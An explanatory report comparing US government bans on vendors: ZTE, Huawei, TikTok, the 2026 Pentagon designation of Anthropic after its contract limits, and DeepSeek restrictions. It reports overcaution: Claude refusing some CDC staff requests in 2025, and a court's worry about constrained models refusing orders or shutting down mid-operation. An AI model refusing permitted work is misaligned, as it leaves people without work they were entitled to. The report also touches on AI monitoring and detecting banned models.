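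Many in Congress objected when the administration let ZTE buy American parts again. The Senate passed a version of the defence act that would have restored the export ban, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped that provision. The final act came a month after the administration's decision. Its Section 889 barred agencies from buying ZTE's products, and that ban is still in force.

Huawei got a series of reprieves instead of a settlement. The Commerce Department put it and 68 affiliates on its trade restriction list on 21 May 2019, so American companies needed a licence to supply them. A day later, Gallagher reports, the department issued a temporary general licence that let some business continue for 90 days. It allowed companies to maintain existing networks and phones, report security flaws and work on 5G standards.

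The department extended this licence several times and ended it only in August 2020, so the 90 days became about 15 months. Cutting off support at once could have made rural American carriers' networks less secure, because they used Huawei equipment that needed software patches. But each extension gave carriers and suppliers a reason to expect another.

Individual licences were a larger exception to the restrictions. The department's official policy was to presume refusal, but between November 2020 and April 2021, under two presidents, it approved licences for at least $61 billion of exports to Huawei. Actual exports may have been much smaller, because not every licensed sale necessarily took place. Huawei stayed on the restriction list throughout, and the department kept tighter limits on 5G technology than on simpler products such as chips for car video screens.

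### The TikTok law that nobody enforced

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or face a ban in the United States. Unlike the 2022 ban of TikTok on government devices, the law affected all American users. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok after 19 January 2025 risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user.

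The D.C. Circuit upheld the TikTok law in December 2024 and rejected, among other claims, the argument that it was a bill of attainder. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the law did not violate the right to free speech. The justices accepted that Congress had good reason to worry about China's access to data on some 170 million American users.

TikTok went offline for a few hours on the weekend of the deadline and came back after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, with binding agreements in place. Trump instead issued five orders telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law.

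| Date of order | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores in January 2025 and restored it in February, after the attorney general assured them that they would not face penalties. On 19 August 2025 the White House opened a TikTok account, although the law banning the app from government devices still kept it off most of them, with some exceptions. The president's use of the app through his staff makes it hard to persuade the public or contractors that it is a serious threat.

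The fifth order also approved a plan for a sale, which closed on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15% of a new company that runs the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. The new company was to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, but ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping businesses.

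### Weak commitment or leverage

The government may never have been fully committed to these bans. It had called ZTE a repeat offender, Huawei a security threat and TikTok a danger to millions of people, then let each carry on when the consequences became clear. ZTE's rescue followed a conversation between two presidents who were also arguing over trade. The TikTok postponements went beyond what the law allowed. A company facing a future ban could reasonably conclude that lobbying and delay are worth trying before it complies.

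A ban can also be read as a means to a settlement. ZTE paid heavily and accepted outside monitors, which it might not have done if it had not lost its supplies. The TikTok law was written to force a sale, and a sale eventually followed. If the aim was to change who controlled the app, the law would have failed if the app had shut down instead.

ZTE fits this second reading best. The government had punished the company for breaking export rules and lying about it, and the settlement addressed that misconduct with a fine, new managers and monitors. It did not address the separate fear that China could exploit ZTE's equipment, which may be why Congress went ahead with its own ban.

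TikTok is a mixed case. ByteDance gave up majority ownership but kept the largest stake the law allowed and an important part of the business. The sale also depended on trade talks with Beijing, whose approval ByteDance needed, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed. For another year, users' data remained exposed to the risk Congress had identified.

Huawei's licences served mainly to protect American carriers and suppliers from a sudden cut-off. In that respect they resemble the Pentagon's temporary waiver under Section 889. They are hard to explain as leverage, because Huawei made no comparable concession in return.

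A ban gives the government leverage only if it can say what the company must do to get the ban lifted. ZTE could replace its managers, and ByteDance could sell TikTok. Huawei has no such way out of Section 889, because it cannot change the Chinese law that worries American officials. This makes the ban a poor bargaining tool but may also help it last, because a president has no obvious deal to strike.

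### Statutes, orders and designations

Bans imposed by statute have held up best in court. The laws against Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok all survived legal challenges, and only Congress can repeal them. But officials still have to enforce them. A banned company has a strong incentive to sue over a ban, but few people could show that a failure to enforce one had personally harmed them, so the TikTok postponements were largely safe from challenge.

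Purchasing bans may be harder for a president to leave unenforced than the TikTok law was. The TikTok law relied on the Justice Department alone, so one order was enough to suspend enforcement. Section 889 is written into contract clauses, and thousands of contracting officers apply it. A president who wanted to ignore it would have to change those officers' instructions, and contractors would still risk whistleblower lawsuits over false certifications.

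An executive order is quicker to issue and easier to undo than a statute because neither step requires a vote in Congress. President Trump first tried to ban TikTok by executive order in August 2020, using emergency economic powers. Courts blocked the ban before it took full effect, finding that those powers do not extend to personal communications and the exchange of information. President Biden revoked the order in June 2021.

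Agency designations fall somewhere in between. A new administration can withdraw one, as happened with Xiaomi, and a court can block one for poor reasoning. But an agency can try again with better evidence, as the Pentagon has done with Hesai. The most secure approach so far has been the one used against Kaspersky, in which an agency acted first and Congress soon put the ban into law.

These comparisons rest on very few cases. Only two of the court rulings concern purchasing bans that Congress wrote against named companies, and one of those came from a trial judge whose decision does not bind other courts. Companies also choose which bans to fight, so the cases may not be typical. All the companies involved had Russian or Chinese roots, and judges might treat a ban on an American company differently.

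## The United States government's attempt to stop using Anthropic's models

Anthropic is an American company whose Claude models read and write text and can carry out tasks on a computer. The models were already running on classified military networks when the government moved to stop using them in February 2026. The dispute began over two conditions in a contract rather than ties to a foreign state.

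### Two limits in a contract

In November 2024 Anthropic, the defence software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced they would offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies in a system certified for classified information, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists several signs that officials trusted Anthropic around that time, none of which the government disputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August GSA, the government's purchasing agency, arranged to offer Claude Gov to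 all three branches of government.

Anthropic required customers to accept a usage policy. By January 2026 the military version allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would attack without human control.

These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but the company could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

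In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all the department's contracts for buying AI.

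Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits by arguing that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake there could be very serious. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A promise to stay within the law would not resolve either concern, since the model could still carry out a lawful attack badly.

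The Pentagon saw a supplier trying to control military decisions, and said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Fortune, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander would understandably object to that. Amodei replied that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", but a limit on a category of use affects operations when someone needs that use at short notice.

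Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not give way by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The court later pointed out that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

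On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The orders of 27 February and the March designations

More than an hour before the deadline, in a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m., President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Pentagon. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

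Hegseth then posted on X. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes the post's most sweeping statement, that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then, after protests, hastily added the kind of surveillance limits Anthropic had wanted.

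The formal designations came on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of national security systems, while 41 U.S.C. 4713 can be used more widely by agencies. Under section 4713, Hegseth determined that buying AI goods or services from Anthropic presented a supply chain risk, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

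Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might get worse as the company introduced new data. He also said the risk had grown during the negotiations, when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, and again when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

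On the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How far the ban reached into contractors' business

Hegseth's post would have been the broadest rule yet for contractors. Part B of Section 889 makes a company give up certain Huawei equipment, but it does not stop the company from selling to Huawei or investing in it. Read literally, the post's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have made Amazon choose between hosting Claude and selling cloud services to the Pentagon.

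Neither law lets the secretary make contractors stop other work with a designated company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no such power in section 3252, and by late March the government's own lawyers had backed away from the post. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told the court contractors could use Claude for other federal agencies and for private customers. The department said they could even use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system, because Anthropic would not then be a subcontractor on the project. The Pentagon could still forbid such use, but only under some other authority.

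| Date | Statement | Effect on a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth's post on X | No commercial activity with Anthropic of any kind |
| 3 March | Section 3252 designation | No Anthropic products or services in procurements for national security systems |
| 5 March | Memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer | Prohibition applies to all defence contractors' contracts with the department, current and future |
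| March | Justice Department's statements in court | No Anthropic subcontracts on Pentagon work; other uses of Claude allowed |

A company might use Claude to help write scheduling software for hospitals and navigation software for the Navy. Under the post, it would have had to drop Claude entirely. Under the Justice Department's reading, it could have kept using Claude for the hospital software and, unless the Navy objected, for the Navy software too. The memo of 5 March conflicted with this reading, since it directed officials to write the restriction into every contract. Contractors had to decide which of these to believe, and they would have learned of the Justice Department's reading, the most lenient of the three, only by following a lawsuit.

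Paige McNamee, citing CNBC, reported that defence technology companies were dropping Claude soon after the post, although Anthropic had publicly argued that Hegseth lacked the authority to restrict them. Fortune also found that some military contractors were cutting ties with Anthropic by 6 March. This was probably sensible, because a company that depends on the Pentagon gains little by relying on a banned supplier's reading of the law, and these companies could buy other AI models.

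Anthropic told the appeals court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That is the company's own estimate, made to support a request for urgent help. Even so, the post changed contractors' behaviour before any court had considered it. Section 889 has almost the opposite weakness, because its legal prohibition is broad but there are few checks on whether contractors obey it.

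### Civilian agencies cut off access within days

Trump's order gave most civilian agencies no phase-out period, and many acted the same day. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. An internal State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, but on 2 March it was still telling staff to work out what depended on the model and what could replace it.

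On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. Over the next week, the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to them, and Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks for all its staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI.

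No earlier vendor ban took effect so quickly. Staff at these agencies mostly reached Claude through a central platform or a website, so one administrator could switch it off for everybody. By contrast, an agency removing Hikvision cameras has to find each one and take it down. But switching off access stops only the use that administrators can see. The court noted that contractors also sell products to the government that contain Claude or were built with its help.

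### Seven months of removal at the Pentagon

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude that quickly. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the two posts. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analyses classified data and suggests which targets to strike first. According to McNamee's summary, sources cited by The Washington Post said that Claude was central to the campaign and that the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready.

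*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports the same use, citing CBS News. The phase-out permitted it, so the military was not breaking the ban, but it was relying in combat on a company it had just described as a possible saboteur. Amodei said it was a priority not to deprive troops of the tools "in the middle of major combat operations".

In a memo on 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The memo also required them to remove the products from the lists and marketplaces that military buyers use. The court's summary of the memo mentions no waiver procedure, but the department had little need for one in the first six months because the phase-out let every unit keep using Claude.

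Some units complied early. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publication Janes that the corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Others resisted. In a March article carried by the radio station WDEZ, people who work with the military said some users were stalling and others planned to return to Claude once the dispute was settled. One IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok, a competing model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers. The contractor also said the department's career IT staff "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI" and hated the order.

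These users had some reason to expect a reversal. Negotiations had come close to a deal even after the memo, and on 26 March the California court issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order and the section 3252 designation. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, and the removal continued.

On 3 September, two days after the internal deadline, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic, because remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had suggested a different view.

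A week later Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) makes clear that Michael meant work on classified systems. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, so the figure is little more than an official's impression. He also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

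On 5 October a Pentagon official said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The same day the BBC published a different account of the preceding weeks. According to Genbeta's summary, former officials and contractors, most of them speaking anonymously, said that the military had used Claude until late September for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Claude was still part of Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, and nobody has explained the delay.

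Michael said on 10 September that about a tenth of the classified work had yet to move, which fits with some use of Claude later that month. The accounts conflict over Maven. Both could be right if Michael meant that other models had become available there while some users kept Claude, but that is a guess. Either account could also be wrong, since Michael had led the negotiations and was defending the ban, and former officials and contractors may not know exactly which model was running on a given day.

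Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir is in a good position to know, but it also sells Maven to the military and has reason to describe the change as painless. His statement supports the claim that use had ended by mid-October but does not establish when it ended.

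### The cost of switching

Michael said that the move had "been great" and that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. His account differed sharply from the IT contractor's view in March. The competing models had improved since then, and the two men may also have heard from different users.

One official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could produce in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the government platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Claude was the better model, but it shows that the ban leaves staff free to pay for Claude themselves. If they used it for official work, the department's network scans would not detect it.

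Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. He said it would have had the same problem if that model had fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses several models, which makes it less dependent on any one company and makes future bans of this kind easier to carry out.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because a company can challenge a section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court, but only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under section 4713.

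The trial court ruled on 27 August, six months after the two posts. The judge found that Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation were all unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judge also found that the company had been entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

By then the Pentagon's technical case had largely failed. Michael had warned of "backdoors" through which Anthropic might control Claude, but the company showed that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. An installed model also doesn't change by itself. To alter Claude, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner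 workings are hard to inspect.

The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had attacked it in the press. The court answered that section 3252 is about adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems, not companies that criticize the government. It also pointed to the government's own conduct, including Michael's friendly email of 4 March and later talks about working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

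The Pentagon also failed to follow required procedures. Its rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the officials who recommended the designation relied instead on an analysis from the chief information officer. Section 3252 allows an exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and neither the memo nor the letters to Congress identified any such measure that the Pentagon had considered. The most obvious one was to stop buying Claude, which everyone agreed it could do. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors, and the court held that they mattered.

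The court set aside the broadest parts of the ban, but it rejected Anthropic's separate claim about the president's constitutional powers and ruled for agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. In refusing, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

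At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported their suggestion that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify his decision. The legal blog Notice & Comment observed that the Pentagon had relied on a rarely used law when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

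On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". The majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and found no unlawful retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation.

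Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic meets the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She presumably thought it did not.

### Why the courts disagreed

Section 3252 applies only to adversaries, which made it awkward to use against an American company with a Top Secret clearance. But Section 4713 does not require the government to show that the company is an enemy.

The courts also focused on different risks. The California case was mainly about whether Anthropic could access a model after delivering it, and the evidence showed that it could not. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried that Claude might refuse an order because of how Anthropic had trained it, which could happen even without a backdoor.

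The one small piece of evidence for this worry is that in 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's built-in caution can interfere with government work, but a specialized version and some testing may be enough to solve this. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's argument would apply to them too, unless what sets Anthropic apart is that it insisted on its limits in the contract.

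The difference in statutes does not fully explain why the courts disagreed. Neither court is bound by the other, and both asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. The California judge thought the government was making an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought it was reacting, as a customer, to contract terms it could not accept. Public statements support the judge's view, since Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and Trump had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". The negotiations give some support to the majority's view, because the Pentagon had wanted the same contract term from every AI supplier since January.

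The narrower ban remains in force for now. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes it as covering the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. It does not cover contractors' private business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and in mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing. The government had appealed the California court's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, so two appeals courts could disagree.

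The civilian agencies' position is less clear. The August ruling found Trump's order unlawful, but an agency can still decide not to use Claude, and many have had months to settle on other models. NASA is the civilian agency most likely to have gone back to Anthropic. It cut off at least some access around the end of February but was deploying Mythos by April, according to news reports that the court cited. According to the same reports, the White House budget office was then preparing procedures so that other agencies could use the model. The March injunction had already blocked Trump's order by then, so these steps do not show that the administration was relaxing its ban by choice.

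### The ban on the five measures

The ban began as an order to the whole government and every military contractor, but it now covers only one department and the work that contractors do for it. That is much narrower than Section 889, though it still includes the uses that the Pentagon says it worries about most.

The Pentagon's 2020 waiver from Section 889 covered food, clothing and other low-risk goods, and the ban stayed in place for sensitive purchases. The government did the reverse with Claude, cutting off civilian offices within days while targeting and intelligence staff kept access for at least six months. Keeping that access makes sense if the military had no substitute ready, but it is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, because a saboteur would have done the most damage in those months.

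Less is known about detection than about the other measures. A unit that uses Claude through Palantir or Amazon may have no contract with Anthropic, so a search of contracts could miss it, and a report or computer program written with Claude has no label showing that it was. The only public evidence that use has ended comes from statements by Pentagon officials and a Pentagon contractor. Officials were similarly sure in 2018 that agencies had dealt with their Kaspersky software, but outside researchers found traces of it on government networks the following year.

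Removal went fairly well by the standards of earlier bans. The Pentagon missed its deadline by about a month and finished a little over seven months after the first order, if its October statement is right. Civilian agencies took just under seven months to confirm that they had dealt with Kaspersky. Small telephone carriers have been replacing their Huawei equipment for years. As with Kaspersky, the Pentagon could buy a similar product and did not have to rebuild any hardware.

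The ban's weak point is that it may not last. Congress has not written it into law, as it did with the Kaspersky ban within three months of that directive. It depends on a single designation, which Hegseth or a successor could withdraw and the full D.C. Circuit could still overturn. At least one other member of the cabinet appears not to favour the designation. Even if the ban ended, Claude would not automatically return to military networks. The Pentagon has spent seven months moving to other suppliers, and no court has held that it must buy from Anthropic.

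## Bans on Chinese AI models and the routes around them

Only Anthropic and the companies it authorizes can supply Claude, so the Pentagon knew which suppliers to ask when it removed the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its main models as open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run the model without the company's help or knowledge. An agency can therefore block DeepSeek's website and still use a DeepSeek model inside a product made in California.

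### What the bans cover

The first bans came within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, Texas barred it from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. On 7 February two members of the House introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, called DeepSeek "a five-alarm national security fire", according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Like the TikTok device ban, these measures deal mainly with an app or website that staff might open, and do little about a copy of the model running in an American data centre.

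Congress went further in the defence authorization law for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to exclude and remove covered AI from its systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. The section defines covered AI mainly by who developed it, according to *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields. The term includes AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, as well as "successor AI" from DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates. It also includes AI from companies based in or under unmitigated influence from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and from companies on two US government lists.

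AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, instead uses "covered artificial intelligence" only for products of DeepSeek, High Flyer and High Flyer's associates, and calls the other firms "covered artificial intelligence companies". But the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* also describes the ban as covering systems from all four countries. A cautious contractor would assume the ban covers Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models as well as DeepSeek's.

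A separate provision of the same law bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the provision uses the term "covered application", which also appears in the TikTok device law. The term describes a chatbot on a phone better than it describes a model's parameters inside another company's software.

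DHS extended the restrictions to civilian agencies with a FASCSA order, the same kind of order that excluded Acronis. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and must remove their products, as well as "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems.

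An agency that wants to keep a product must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. The order calls this an exception, but it works as a waiver because CISA must approve each request. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. Sixty days is short because agencies may not know which models their tools are built on, and an agency that discovers a DeepSeek model inside a product in November may have missed the deadline.

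DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer that the DHS order names. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, along with five Chinese companies that the order does not ban, of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models.

The U.S. Senate's *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025) would bar federal contractors from using DeepSeek on federal contracts. The No Adversarial AI Act would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the body that recommends FASCSA orders, publish a list of AI that a foreign adversary produces or develops. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) names the adversaries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *No Adversarial AI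 Act* (2025), agencies would have 90 days to review listed products and consider removing them. A product could come off the list if the council certified that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before early January 2027.

### GSA's retreat from a complete ban

GSA tried to write a broader rule into its own contracts. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". The draft prohibited foreign systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. A contractor could have broken that rule by using one piece of open-source software from France.

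In June GSA replaced the prohibition with a duty to "maximize the use of" models that meet American tests of jurisdiction and control, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the tests ruled out a core model from any entity that an adversary government directs, influences or controls. Incidental foreign components could stay if they added no security risk.

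Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected that the draft might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, partly addresses their objection. A main contractor doesn't have to pass the foreign-control terms down for a "fully open" model, whose maker publishes its parameters, code and training data. Open-weight models don't get this exemption, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). DeepSeek's models don't qualify because the company does not publish its training data.

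The table compares how the main measures define their targets.

| Measure | Who must comply | Target | Models that others derive from DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bans, early 2025 | State agencies | DeepSeek on government devices or networks | Mostly outside |
| Section 1532, December 2025 | Pentagon and its contractors | AI by developer, including "successor AI" | Unclear |
| Section 6604, December 2025 | Intelligence agencies | A "covered application" | Probably outside |
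| DHS order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies | DeepSeek, its affiliates, their products and third-party products | Inside, at least for removal |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Contractors selling AI under contracts with the clause | Models by origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control | Probably inside |

Other governments also began by restricting access to the service. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Australia ordered its agencies the same month to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" from government systems and devices. "Products" could include downloaded parameters, but the wording does not clearly cover a model that an Australian company adapted from DeepSeek's.

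### How a model reaches an agency

An agency can use a Chinese model without dealing with its developer. The table shows how each route affects data, continuity of service and detection, using DeepSeek as the example.

| Route | Data sent to DeepSeek | DeepSeek's power to cut off service | What a network scan shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or website | Yes | Yes | Usually traffic to DeepSeek |
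| A cloud company's copy | No, under normal hosting | No | Traffic to the cloud company |
| A contractor's tool that calls DeepSeek's servers | Whatever the contractor passes on | Yes | Traffic to the contractor |
| A contractor's tool that calls a copy hosted elsewhere | No | No | Traffic to the contractor |
| Parameters downloaded to the agency's own computers | No | No | Possibly a server, but rarely the model's name |
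| A new model that another company trained from the parameters or on their outputs | No | No | At most the new product's name |

DeepSeek's app is the easiest route to block. An administrator can search devices for it and block connections to DeepSeek's servers, though a phone using a mobile network may still reach them.

Cloud companies offer DeepSeek's R1 model without the connection to China that DeepSeek's own app has. Microsoft and Amazon made R1 available on their cloud services within two weeks of its release. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, partly because of where the data would go. Banning the app while selling access to the model makes sense if the main danger is the Chinese server. An agency that uses a cloud version still depends on the cloud company, which can withdraw the model,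 but the agency's account settings and bills should show which models it uses.

A contractor's tool can be worse than the app because the agency may have more trouble detecting the banned model. Suppose an agency uploads complaints from the public to a contractor's website for summarizing, and the contractor sends each one to DeepSeek. The agency's network records show only a connection to the contractor. As with Claude inside Palantir's Maven system, the agency may have no contract with the model's developer. The GSA clause helps because it treats any firm that supplies part of the contract and handles government data as a subcontractor.

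Running a downloaded model creates no traffic to China. An administrator can search servers for files with DeepSeek in their names, but that would miss renamed files. Comparing each file's digital fingerprint with the published file's would catch an exact copy under any name, but not a compressed or retrained copy, because even a small change to the parameters changes the fingerprint.

### Retrained and imitated models

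A company can turn DeepSeek's model into its own product by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. A coding company might use thousands of programming tasks and their solutions. The new model has different parameters and usually a new name, but it builds on everything DeepSeek's model learned.

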